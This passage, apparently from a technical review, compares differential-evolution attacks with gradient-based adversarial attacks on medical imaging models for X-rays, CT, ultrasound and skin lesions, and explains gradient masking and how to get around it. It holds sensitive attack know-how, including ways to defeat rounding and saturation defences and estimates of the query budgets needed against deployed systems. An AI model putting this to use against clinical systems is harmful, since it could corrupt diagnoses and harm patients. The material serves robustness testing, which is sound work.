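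Binary cross-entropy adds up $-\log p$ over the pixels, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a pixel's correct label. Focal loss multiplies each of these terms by $(1-p)^2$, which greatly reduces the weight of pixels that the model already gets right. The last option combines focal loss with Dice loss, which is one minus a Dice score calculated from probabilities. Wang and Xu had trained all four models with this combined loss. The average Dice scores were:

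| Model | No attack | Binary cross-entropy | Focal loss | Focal and Dice loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with VGG | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| U-Net with ResNeXt-101 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| U-Net with EfficientNet-B7 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| U-Net++ with EfficientNet-B7 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The training loss, which is the usual choice for FGSM, produced the weakest attack on every model. A likely reason is that focal loss concentrates on pixels that are already wrong, and making them more wrong does not change the mask. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 at one pixel and 0.1 at another, binary cross-entropy is nine times as sensitive to the model's raw score at the second pixel as at the first, while focal loss is about 380 times as sensitive.

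*A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (2024) describes a white-box attack by Gu and colleagues that gives more weight to pixels whose predicted class it has not yet changed than to those whose class it has.

The loss used for FGSM could easily decide how it compares with DEAttack. A gradient-free attack that reduced the ResNeXt-101 model's Dice score to 0.50 would beat FGSM with the training loss but lose to FGSM with binary cross-entropy. FGSM also represents gradient-based attacks poorly because it takes only one step.

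Differential evolution has an advantage over gradient-based attacks because it can minimise the Dice score of the finished mask directly. That score stays constant until a pixel crosses the threshold and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based attack therefore needs a smooth substitute loss, which can be a poor match for the attacker's goal.

Wang and Xu also conclude that the two models with the best clean scores, both built on EfficientNet-B7, were the most vulnerable. This holds for focal loss and the combined loss. Binary cross-entropy produced the strongest attack, but under it the U-Net with EfficientNet-B7 kept the highest Dice score of the four models and lost the smallest share of its original score, about 43%. The ranking of models by robustness can therefore depend on which loss the attacker uses.

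### Choosing the wrong mask in advance

A badly broken mask might alert a doctor, so some attackers aim for a mask that looks plausible. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* describes the adaptive segmentation mask attack, which Ozbulak and colleagues tested on a U-Net that marks the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The attacker chooses a realistic but incorrect mask and uses gradients to move the model's prediction towards it. Dong and colleagues explain that the attack adapts both the mask it works with and the size of the perturbation. They call this the first study of how vulnerable medical segmentation is to adversarial examples.

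A targeted attack succeeds when the model's prediction has a high IoU, a measure of overlap, with the mask the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds when the prediction has a low IoU with the true mask.

Later gradient-based attacks calculate the perturbation differently. *Target Attack on Biomedical Image Segmentation Model* uses gradients from several scales within the network instead of only the gradient of the final loss. The attack is also designed to make the network, a U-Net that marks skin lesions, output a mask chosen in advance.

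*Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* proposes an attack method for several types of medical image, including CT scans, retinal photographs and endoscopy. Its objective combines a deviation term, which pushes the model's output away from the correct answer, with a stabilisation term, which keeps the variance of the perturbation low. Dong and colleagues explain that the stabilisation term helps the attack avoid local optima, so an attacker can try to address that problem while still using gradients.

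Differential evolution could also target a chosen mask by maximising the predicted mask's IoU with it. This would probably be much harder than lowering the Dice score. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack rarely produced a particular wrong class on the original CIFAR-10 images, and a chosen mask specifies the outcome for thousands of pixels.

### Other attacks that rely on queries

Only two of the medical segmentation attacks in Dong and colleagues' survey rely on querying the target model. They are DEAttack and a version of Square Attack by Li and colleagues. Square Attack is a random search that changes square patches of the image. Li and colleagues tested their version on X-rays.

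*Black box attack method of medical image segmentation neural network* (2022), a patent from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, appears to cover the same work. It describes a search, under an L-infinity budget, for perturbations that minimise the expected Dice score of the foreground (the organ or lesion). The attacker draws a perturbation from a probability distribution, submits the altered image and adjusts the distribution according to the result. This method keeps the information from earlier queries in the distribution's parameters, rather than in a population of candidates as differential evolution does.

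Li and colleagues save queries much as DEAttack does, by limiting the search area. The patent uses the correct mask to concentrate on important foreground pixels, and the survey describes a learned variance used to confine the attack's samples to a small area. The patent claims larger segmentation errors than other methods, though its abstract gives no figures. An attacker without the correct mask would have to rely on the predicted one, which may miss part of the lesion.

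A more recent study reports detailed results but does not use differential evolution. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon attacked a U-Net on 31 images, each of a different thyroid nodule. The attacker received only the finished mask and could send up to 500 queries per image.

They designed two attacks for ultrasound. One adds noise that resembles speckle, the natural graininess of ultrasound images, and concentrates it near the edge of the predicted nodule. The other changes a band of frequencies across the whole image, which disturbs its texture. Both try random settings within fixed ranges and keep the most damaging result. For comparison, the researchers also ran SimBA, which alters randomly chosen pixels one at a time and keeps a change only if it lowers the Dice score:

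| | Dice | IoU | L2 distance | Largest change to a pixel (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Speckle noise | 0.47 | 0.35 | 5.9 | 0.27 |
| Frequency change | 0.65 | 0.53 | 5.0 | 0.09 |
| SimBA | 0.75 | not given | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Dietrich and McShannon suggest that generic pixel changes may be much less effective than changes designed for ultrasound. However, the speckle perturbation was about 20 times as large as SimBA's in L2 distance. SimBA changed each pixel by only 0.05, so its L2 distance of 0.29 corresponds to about 34 altered pixels out of 65,536. It tried at least 250 pixels in its 500 queries, but most of these small changes probably did not change the final mask, so the attack discarded them. The experiment mainly shows that 500 queries are too few for an attack that builds its perturbation one small pixel change at a time.

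The two ultrasound attacks are easier to compare because their L2 distances were similar. The speckle noise lowered the Dice score by 0.29, while the frequency change lowered it by 0.11. Concentrating the perturbation near the edge may have helped. The speckle attack also made much larger changes to individual pixels, up to 0.27, or about 69 brightness levels. The researchers judged visibility with a similarity score and did not ask radiologists whether they could see the noise.

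The average drop was 0.29, but drops for individual nodules ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. All the searches used the true mask to calculate the Dice score, so Dietrich and McShannon describe their results as a worst-case test.

The speckle attack would suit differential evolution. Three numbers control where the noise is strongest, how widely it spreads and how strong it is, so a candidate would need no more numbers than in a greyscale one-pixel attack, yet it could change a large part of the image. If the attacker kept the underlying noise pattern fixed, 500 queries would be enough for 20 initial candidates and 24 generations. Whether this would do more damage than the random search is untested.

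### Promptable models and transformers

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a general-purpose segmentation model that marks whatever the user indicates with a point, a box or a text description. Researchers have adapted it to medical images, but published evolutionary attacks on SAM or its medical versions are hard to find.

The closest evidence comes from Jankowski and colleagues, who attacked SAM with text prompts. White-box attacks worked, but the two black-box attacks they tried did not. One was a version of SimBA that adds wave patterns to the image instead of changing single pixels. The other used PGD to fool several substitute models at once, then tested the result on SAM. Neither keeps a population of candidates or combines them as differential evolution does, so their failure is only indirect evidence about it.

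SAM's image encoder is a transformer, and studies disagree about whether transformers make segmentation more robust. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Segmentation Methods* trained five models on breast ultrasound images, including SAM and a smaller version, and attacked them with five gradient-based methods. The convolutional networks kept more of their accuracy. Malik (2024) compared models for three-dimensional medical scans and found that transformers were generally more robust, although white-box attacks damaged every type of model. The scans, models and training all differed, so the disagreement may not come from the type of network. Neither result shows which models would best withstand an attack such as differential evolution, which uses only a model's outputs.

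Prompts also increase the number of queries such a search needs. The same altered image can produce a good or bad mask depending on where the doctor clicks, which the attacker may not know in advance. To find a candidate that works reliably, the attacker would need to test each one with several prompts. With five prompts per candidate, a budget of 500 queries would be enough to test only 100 candidates.

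## When does differential evolution beat gradient-based attacks?

Gradient-based attacks did far more damage than one-pixel attacks in the two main medical studies that ran both. But the attacks had very different budgets, so the results don't establish which search method is better. Differential evolution is most useful when the attacker has no gradient to follow, or a misleading one. The alternatives in those cases are random search and adversarial examples made on another model.

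### What a fair comparison keeps the same

Researchers can rank two attacks only if they test them on the same model and images, with the same allowed perturbations, the same definition of success and comparable limits on queries or computing time. The gradient-based attack should use several steps, a suitable loss and a few random restarts, because an attack that beats a single FGSM step may still lose to PGD.

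Researchers may deliberately compare white-box PGD with black-box differential evolution to measure how much access to the model's weights helps an attacker. But if differential evolution performs worse, the reason may be its lack of access to the weights rather than the quality of its search.

A one-pixel success rate and an L-infinity success rate cannot be ranked against each other, because the two attacks choose from different perturbations. Consider two changes to a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, and a linear model in which every weight is 0.01 in size:

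| Change | L0 | L-infinity | L2 | Largest effect on the model's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 224 brightness levels | 1 | 224 | 224 | 0.009 |
| Every pixel by 1 brightness level | 50,176 | 1 | 224 | 1.97 |

The two changes have the same L2 size, but the second has 224 times the effect. In a model that ignores every pixel except one, which has a weight of 5, the first change can move the sum by 4.4 and the second by only 0.02. The better attack on one model is nearly useless on the other, so a one-pixel success rate of 30% and a PGD success rate of 100% measure different weaknesses.

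The mix of test images can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack. Tsai, Lin and Lee ran 100 one-pixel attacks on each of seven classes of skin lesion, and the success rates average 32%. In *LatAtk*, a 2025 study that uses the same collection of skin images, 60% of the test images are moles, the class that Tsai, Lin and Lee found hardest to attack. With that mix, their seven rates would average about 16%.

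### What a gradient costs

A single backward pass gives all 150,528 derivatives for a 224 by 224 colour image. An attacker who sees only outputs can halve the 301,000 queries needed for a two-sided estimate by nudging each value in one direction only. This is called a one-sided finite difference:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes only the $i$th value. The attacker needs 150,529 queries per gradient estimate, one for the original image and one for each value. Twenty steps of PGD need 20 backward passes, or about three million queries if the derivatives are estimated.

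A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model once. Twenty-step PGD therefore takes about as much computation as 60 queries, and a differential evolution search with 100 candidates and 100 generations takes about 170 times as much as the PGD attack. Wang and colleagues claim that DGDE, their pixel-removing attack, requires minimal computing resources because it calculates no gradients. An attack that avoids gradients doesn't need the model's weights, but it usually takes more computation.

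Differential evolution doesn't estimate derivatives, so it needs far fewer queries than an attack that estimates every one. It also copes better with rounded outputs. Suppose the linear model has weights of 0.01 and gives a probability of exactly 0.95. Raising one value by 1/255 changes the probability by about 0.000002, so a service that rounds to four decimals would return 0.9500 for every finite-difference query. Raising one value from 0 to 1 changes the probability by about 0.0005, which is still visible after rounding. An attack that makes large changes to a few pixels can therefore get useful feedback even when rounding hides the effect of finite-difference steps.

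### Chest X-rays

Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten attacks on two convolutional networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Nasnet-Large. The networks had to decide whether an X-ray showed any of 14 diseases. The test set contained 93 images with a disease and 107 without. These were the accuracies after the main attacks:

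| Attack | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Nasnet-Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 73% |
| Five gradient-based attacks, white-box | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| The same five attacks, made on the other network | 43% to 46% | 51% to 53% |
| Local search over pixels | 65% | 32% |
| Single pixel | 70% | 73% |
| Gaussian blur | 4% | 6% |

The single-pixel attack never fooled either network, while the gradient-based attacks always found an adversarial example. But these attacks had no fixed perturbation limit. Each one increased the perturbation until the label changed, then looked for the smallest change that still worked. Their success therefore doesn't show that they would work within a particular budget. The researchers rated the gradient-based perturbations as the hardest to see. Blurring was almost as damaging, but people could easily notice it.

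Tsai, Lin and Lee changed the label of 64% of the normal X-rays in their pneumonia dataset by altering one pixel in each. These X-rays were greyscale, so the result contradicts an earlier conclusion by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues that the single-pixel attack works on colour images but not on greyscale X-rays.

The software may explain the failure better. The researchers cite Su and colleagues' attack but used Foolbox, a library of ready-made attacks. According to *Score-based attacks*, a page of Foolbox's documentation, the single-pixel attack sets a pixel to the minimum or maximum value and tries at most 1,000 pixels by default, about 2% of the positions in a 224 by 224 image. Each trial is separate, without the population and mutation that differential evolution uses. If the version used in 2018 worked the same way, the study did not test differential evolution.

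The study also replaced max pooling with average pooling in both networks. Pooling shrinks a layer's output by reducing each small block of values to one number, either the largest or the average. The researchers expected averaging to resist attacks on a few pixels, because a single extreme value would count for less. On Nasnet-Large, local search no longer reduced the accuracy. On Inception-ResNet-v2, the change made no clear difference: accuracy after local search was 62%, compared with 65% before the replacement. The white-box gradient-based attacks reduced the accuracy of both modified networks to zero.

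### Lung nodules and an ensemble

The other direct comparison concerns CT scans of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, attacked three networks that predict whether a nodule is malignant:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.1% | 75.5% | 76% |
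| One-pixel attack | 72.15% | 73% | 73% |
| FGSM | 46.4% | 39.24% | 39.71% |

FGSM did far more damage on all three networks, although it takes only one step. But the experiment doesn't show how a gradient-based attack limited to one pixel would have performed. The abstract doesn't give the FGSM limit or the search settings for the one-pixel attack.

Paul and colleagues then combined two defences by training an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and adding adversarial images to the training set. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on medical imaging understanding systems* (Paul, Goldgof and colleagues, 2023), a patent from the same group, describes how such an ensemble works. Each network gives a probability for the image, and the system combines these to choose the label. Suppose three networks give a malignant nodule probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. If an attack reduces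 only the first, to 0.1, the average is still 0.57 and the label stays correct.

With both defences, accuracy was 82.27% after FGSM and 81.43% after the one-pixel attack, so the large gap between the two attacks had disappeared. Both figures are higher than any single network's accuracy on unaltered images, so the defended system was probably more accurate than those networks before the attacks. How much the attacks still reduced its accuracy is unclear without its accuracy on unaltered images.

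How well an ensemble resists attack also depends on which model the attacker targeted. Images made to fool one network may not fool the others, as in the example above. A differential evolution search could instead use the ensemble's combined probability as its fitness, and a white-box attacker could follow the gradient of the networks' average output. Either attack would test the ensemble harder than reusing images made for a single network.

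Newer medical comparisons mostly omit differential evolution. The six attacks compared with LatAtk all use gradients, and a 2022 study described below used random search as its query-based attack. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) still describes research on attacks against chest X-ray models as comparatively limited.

### Why medical models yield so easily to gradients

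Ma and colleagues used PGD with a perturbation limit of only 0.3/255 to reduce a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to below 1%. *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2021) summarises their two explanations for such results. One is that biological texture contains many areas where a small change can mislead the model. The other is that researchers usually use networks designed for everyday photographs, and these networks have more parameters than a medical task needs.

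The first explanation would also account for some of the gap between the two kinds of attack. An attack that changes every pixel can exploit all of the sensitive areas at once, while a one-pixel attack can exploit only one. If no single area is enough to change the model's prediction, only the first attack succeeds.

The survey also says that researchers use gradient-based attacks so often because they are the most efficient. But early studies in this field mainly tested well-known attacks such as FGSM and PGD, so their results don't show how these attacks compare with differential evolution.

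### When the attacker doesn't have the weights

Without the weights, an attacker can use differential evolution, but also a transfer attack, which needs no exploratory queries.

In the study by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, transferred gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy by 13 to 27 percentage points across all versions of the networks, while the single-pixel attack had no effect. These results probably underestimate what transferred attacks can do, because the attacks stopped at the smallest perturbation that fooled the first network, which typically gave the wrong class a probability of only 0.50 to 0.55. An image that barely fools one model may easily fail to fool another. Finlayson and colleagues' transfer attack, which did not stop at the decision boundary, did far more damage.

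*LatAtk* is designed to make transfer more reliable. A U-Net first marks the lesion, and a generator network then produces a perturbation for that area alone. The attacker trains the generator with gradients from a substitute model. The loss has three parts, which reward wrong labels, disrupt the features the substitute relies on most, and preserve the image's texture. After training, the generator needs only one pass to produce a perturbation, whereas PGD computes a new gradient at every step.

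The study used four convolutional networks, each in turn as the substitute, and attacked the other three as well as an ensemble. That gives 16 combinations for each dataset. The success rates on models with more than two classes were:

| Attack | Skin lesions | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14% to 24% | 52% to 93% |
| PGD | 16% to 33% | 52% to 94% |
| LatAtk | 43% to 86% | 78% to 94% |

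LatAtk had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations on skin lesions. On retinal photographs, at least one older attack beat it in 11 of the 16 combinations, although the paper claims that LatAtk consistently transfers better. The dataset mattered at least as much as the method, since even FGSM fooled most of the retinal models without querying them.

These percentages should be treated with caution. The paper gives the perturbation limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, or about 2.5 and 25 brightness levels. Its formula for the success rate requires the substitute model, but not the target model, to classify the original image correctly. The target models misclassified 9% to 13% of the skin images and 13% to 18% of the retinal ones before any attack, so some of those errors may count as successes.

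One of the competing attacks, VMI-FGSM, also has suspicious results. Its success rate against the skin model based on ResNet50 is 57.81% with each of three substitute models. The attacker computes a different gradient on each substitute, so three identical rates are very unlikely and may come from a copying error.

The conditions also favoured transfer. All four networks started from ImageNet weights, and the substitutes and targets were trained on the same medical dataset. An attacker who has to collect images elsewhere may do worse.

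Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022) removed this advantage in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?* by preparing their FGSM and PGD attacks on an unrelated dataset. They compared these attacks with Square Attack, the random search over square patches. On lung X-rays, one network's accuracy was 84% after FGSM, 85% after PGD and 86% after Square Attack. Square Attack distorted the images less, with a similarity score of 83%, compared with 76% to 78% for the other two.

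On tissue slides, PGD reduced accuracy to 53% and Square Attack reduced it to 62% at a similar level of distortion. The test set had only 60 images, so the difference amounts to five images. Square Attack uses the target model's outputs, which should give it an advantage over PGD perturbations prepared on another model, but it may have had too few queries to benefit.

Maliamanis and colleagues proposed an attack that needs neither a substitute model nor queries. It breaks the image into mathematical components called moments and rebuilds it without those that carry the finest detail. This reduced the same X-ray network's accuracy to 83%, with a similarity score of 91%. A search that uses thousands of queries should at least do better than this kind of fixed change.

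None of these studies compares transfer attacks with differential evolution, so there is no evidence from medical imaging that differential evolution is the better choice when the attacker lacks the model's weights. The main advantage of differential evolution is that the attacker sees whether each change works on the actual target and can continue if the first attempt fails. An attacker can also combine the methods by starting the population from transferred perturbations. BMI-FGSM is another option for changing the whole image, though it needs many queries.

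### When part of the system has no derivative

Medical systems often include steps besides the network, such as rounding brightness values, compressing the image or applying decision rules to the network's output. Rounding turns a brightness of 100.2 into 100, and a slightly higher value gives the same result. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a gradient computed through the rounding step gives an attacker no useful information.

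Differential evolution needs no adjustment when the system includes a step that gradients can't pass through, such as rounding, because every query goes through the whole system. But an attacker with the weights can often skip that step, compute the gradient for the rest of the network, and then check the altered image on the full system. For example, rounding doesn't change a perturbation of exactly two brightness levels.

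Resizing can cause a similar problem even though it is differentiable. Maliamanis and colleagues point out that the user of an image analysis system may not know the network's input size, because the software converts the image internally. An attacker who perturbs the image at the wrong size may lose part of the effect. A search that submits complete images accounts for the conversion automatically, but a gradient-based attack can also include it if the attacker knows how it works.

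Gradient-based attacks are hardest to use when the target is a non-differentiable model, such as a set of decision trees. Even then, the attacker can train a neural network to imitate the target and try a transfer attack. Random search also works on such targets, so differential evolution is an option but not necessarily the best one.

### When only a few pixels may change

A very small L0 budget is the condition under which differential evolution has the best chance of beating a gradient-based attack directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, write the attacker's problem as

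$$\min_{r}\; f_y(x+r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert r\rVert_0\le l$$

where $r$ is the perturbation, $f_y$ is the probability of the original class and $l$ is the number of pixels that may change. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) defines a related problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest number of pixels that changes the decision. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack addresses the first problem, and DGDE the second.

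Sparse gradient-based attacks, such as JSMA and FIGA, use derivatives to choose which pixels to change. Derivatives quickly narrow down tens of thousands of positions, but they describe only the effect of small changes, and a one-pixel attack usually makes a large change.

An invented network with two pixels, both at a brightness of 0.5, shows how this can go wrong. Its score for the wrong class is

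$$s = x_1 + \max(0,\,10x_2-8)$$

The score's derivative is 1 with respect to the first pixel and 0 with respect to the second, because $10x_2-8$ is negative at 0.5. A gradient-based attack therefore picks the first pixel. Raising that pixel to 1 adds 0.5 to the score, while raising the second to 1 would add 2. Differential evolution can find the second pixel because it tests large changes directly.

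However, a white-box attacker can run the same test. Trying black and white at every position of a 224 by 224 greyscale image would take under two minutes on the attacker's own computer, assuming a speed of 1,000 images per second. This search would also be guaranteed to find the best black or white pixel, which differential evolution is not.

Exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of pixels the attacker can change grows. There are about 2.7 billion trillion ways to choose five pixels from 50,176. An attacker who has the model's weights could use the gradient to select a few hundred promising positions, then use differential evolution to choose among them. However, a shortlist based only on derivatives could leave out a pixel like the second one in the example.

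The attacker can also shorten the search without a gradient by restricting it to part of the image. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, Wang, Chen and colleagues restricted one-pixel attacks to either the main object or the background. Attacks on either region could succeed, but the main object was far more vulnerable. In a medical image, the corresponding region might be the lesion, though the edge of the body or an area of unusual texture could also matter.

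When an attacker doesn't have the model's weights, the strongest competitor to differential evolution may be a better random search, such as Sparse-RS for L0 budgets. Sparse-RS starts with a random set of pixels, replaces some of them or changes their colours, and keeps the change if it moves the model's score in the right direction. Each query can therefore build on the previous one, whereas differential evolution divides its queries among a population. With 10,100 queries, Sparse-RS can make about 10,000 successive attempts to improve one solution, while a population of 100 goes through only 100 generations.

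Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with a random search that tried unrelated pixels and didn't use the results of earlier attempts, so their comparison doesn't answer the question. Differential evolution's diverse population may still be an advantage. Finding out which method works better on medical images would require running both with the same number of pixels and queries, which no published medical study appears to have done.

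DEAttack's claim to beat gradient-based methods on segmentation doesn't settle the matter either, because the budgets may have differed.

### When one perturbation has to fool many images

The strongest reported result for differential evolution under a shared L-infinity limit comes from everyday photographs. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues, 2020) introduces DEceit, an attack that searches for one perturbation to use on many images. Its fitness is the number of images whose predicted label changes. The attacker doesn't need probabilities because this number rises gradually over thousands of images, whereas for a single image it could only be 0 or 1 and would give the search little guidance.

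The table shows the share of ImageNet predictions that each attack changed. All the attacks except the one in the last row could change every pixel by up to 10 brightness levels:

| Attack | VGG16 | Inception V3 | GoogleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEceit | 84.0% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| GAP, white-box | 83.7% | 82.7% | not given |
| NAG, white-box | 77.6% | 90.4% | not given |
| UAP, white-box | 78.4% | not given | 77.7% |
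| DEceit, 10 pixels by up to 128 levels | 46.8% | 44.2% | 44.4% |

DEceit slightly outperformed the best white-box attack on VGG16 but did clearly worse than NAG on Inception V3. Ghosh and colleagues took the other attacks' success rates from the original papers, so small gaps could come from differences in test procedure.

DEceit used 50 candidates over 50 generations, or 2,500 evaluations. Each evaluation tested the perturbation on 20,000 images, for a total of about 50 million queries. An attacker could hardly send that many queries to a hospital's system, but might be able to run them on a downloaded copy of the model.

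The result is also surprising because 2,500 evaluations are very few for a search this large. A candidate that changes every pixel contains 250,880 numbers, since DEceit stores each pixel's position as well as its colour changes. The image quality reported for VGG16 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 5.6 brightness levels, and random values between −10 and 10 would give about 5.8. Testing unoptimised noise with the same limit would therefore show how much the search contributed. Ghosh and colleagues compared DEceit with random changes only when few pixels were altered.

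### When the gradient is misleading

A model's gradient can exist but point in a direction that is useless to the attacker. PGD may then fail while differential evolution finds adversarial examples within the same budget. Zhang, Shin and colleagues may have seen a mild case of this on LeNet5, where PGD did slightly worse than their gradient-free attack.

If differential evolution succeeds on images where a gradient-based attack fails, it has beaten that particular attack, but Square Attack or another random search might have found the same weakness with fewer queries. A white-box attacker can also change the loss, add restarts or replace the part of the model that distorts the gradient. If the gradient-based attack then succeeds on the same images, differential evolution has no general advantage on that model.

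## What is gradient masking, and how do gradient-free attacks reveal it?

Gradient masking makes a model look robust because its gradient no longer leads an attacker to adversarial examples, although those examples still exist. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, use the term for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One of their examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. A tiny change to the image rarely changes which training images are closest, so the attacker has no gradient to follow, but a slightly larger change can still change the label.

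A gradient-free attack can expose gradient masking because it tests altered images directly. But some models hide their outputs as well as their gradients, and differential evolution can fail against these too.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking that result from the design of a defence.

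Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The cause may be a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or a numerical error in the software.

Random gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run, such as resizing the image by a random amount. The attacker computes the gradient for one choice, but the model then makes another. Suppose the derivative for one pixel is +2, −1 and +0.5 in three runs. An attacker who used only the second run would move the pixel the wrong way, because the average is +0.5.

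Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs many steps in a row, each using the output of the one before. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps halves the derivative, the gradient becomes about $10^{30}$ times smaller, and if each step doubles it, the gradient becomes about $10^{30}$ times larger. PixelDefend, a defence that adjusts an image to look more like the training data before classifying it, has this problem.

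Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, leaving out those that came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on one of these effects, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, which teaches the model to classify adversarial examples correctly, and their claims held up.

### Rounding hides the gradient but not the scores

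The three-pixel classifier used earlier to explain FGSM also shows how rounding masks a gradient. It computes $z = 6x_1 - 4x_2 - 3x_3$ and gives a pneumothorax probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a defence first rounds each pixel to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The image (0.50, 0.25, 0.60) becomes (0.50, 0.25, 0.50), and the probability is 0.62.

Moving any pixel by 0.01 leaves the rounded image unchanged. All three derivatives are therefore zero, and an FGSM step does not move the image at all. Larger changes can still affect the score:

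| Change to the image | After rounding | Probability of pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.25, 0.50) | 0.62 |
| First pixel lowered to 0.40 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.50) | 0.62 |
| First pixel lowered to 0.30 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | 0.27 |
| Third pixel raised to 0.63 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.75) | 0.44 |

If differential evolution can set one pixel to any value, it will soon try a change like the one in the third row. The last row shows that an adversarial example also exists within an L-infinity limit of 0.03. If the search samples candidates uniformly within that limit, about one in 12 will raise the third pixel past the rounding boundary at 0.625. An initial population of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of these.

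The third pixel happens to lie close to a boundary, but a real image has thousands of pixels, so some will always be close to one. Reducing an image to eight brightness levels puts the levels about 36 steps apart on the usual 0 to 255 scale. If the original values are spread evenly, a shift of 6 steps takes about one pixel in six across a boundary, and each of those pixels changes by 36, so the average change is still 6. In a linear model, rounding therefore makes the effect of a perturbation less even but does not reduce it on average.

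### A saturated probability can hide both

Now suppose an undefended classifier of the same form gives an X-ray a raw score, or logit, of $z = 40$. The probability of pneumothorax should then be about $4\times10^{-18}$ below 1. A 32-bit number cannot store a value that close to 1, so the software rounds it to exactly 1. If the software computes the gradient from this stored probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p-1$, which is zero. Backpropagation multiplies by this derivative to get the loss gradient for each pixel, so every pixel's gradient is zero as well.

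Differential evolution has the same problem if it compares candidates only by the stored probability, which stays at exactly 1 until $z$ falls below about 17. A candidate that lowers $z$ from 40 to 20 is halfway to flipping the label, but it still ties with its parent. The search therefore cannot build on partial progress, and it succeeds only if a candidate happens to lower $z$ by a very large amount at once.

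An attacker can solve this problem by reading another output. If the model has two softmax outputs and the logits differ by 40, it also returns a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$ for "no finding", which a 32-bit number can store. Narrowing the gap to 39 raises this probability to about $1.2\times10^{-17}$, so a search that maximises it can still rank candidates. If the service rounds its outputs to four decimals, both values become 0.0000 and the search can't distinguish between the two candidates.

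Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found saturated probabilities in ordinary classifiers that distinguish filled from empty bubbles on ballot papers. When the logits for a network's two softmax outputs differed by about 98, the smaller probability became zero and the gradient vanished, but the gradient did not vanish at a difference of about 37. A ResNet-20 trained only on clear cases had a zero gradient at the first PGD step on all 1,000 clear images tested.

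The researchers had not added any defence, so training on an easy two-class task was enough to cause masking. A very confident medical classifier with two classes could have the same problem.

They repaired the attack by using the difference between the logits as the loss, which does not saturate. The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. These are the results for a ResNet-20 whose training set also included ambiguous marks:

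| L-infinity limit | Accuracy with the usual loss | Accuracy with the logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

When the attack used the usual loss, the network appeared more robust at larger perturbation limits. True robustness cannot increase this way, because a larger limit also allows every smaller perturbation. The version trained only on clear cases kept 100% accuracy at every limit under the original attack. The repaired attack reduced its accuracy to zero at 255/255, but only to 99.5% at 16/255. Masking had hidden this network's weakness to large perturbations, but it was not the only reason the network withstood small ones.

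Defensive distillation, an early defence, also saturates the output. It divides the logits by a number called the temperature during training, but not when the model is in use. With a temperature of 20, an image with a probability of 0.88 in training has a logit gap of 40 in use. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, and that attacking the logits restored it to almost 100%. This kind of masking doesn't affect label-only attacks because they don't use the probability.

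### What the comparison proves

If a gradient-free attack succeeds on an image where PGD failed within the same perturbation budget, then PGD missed an adversarial example. This is evidence of gradient masking, although PGD may have failed because it had too few steps or a poor step size. A tester should therefore rerun PGD with better settings before concluding that the model masks its gradients.

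A model may not be robust even if the gradient-free attack also fails. For example, PGD and differential evolution could both fail on the saturated X-ray classifier, while an attack on its logits might succeed immediately. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack, but warn that thresholding a model's outputs can also make gradient-free attacks fail.

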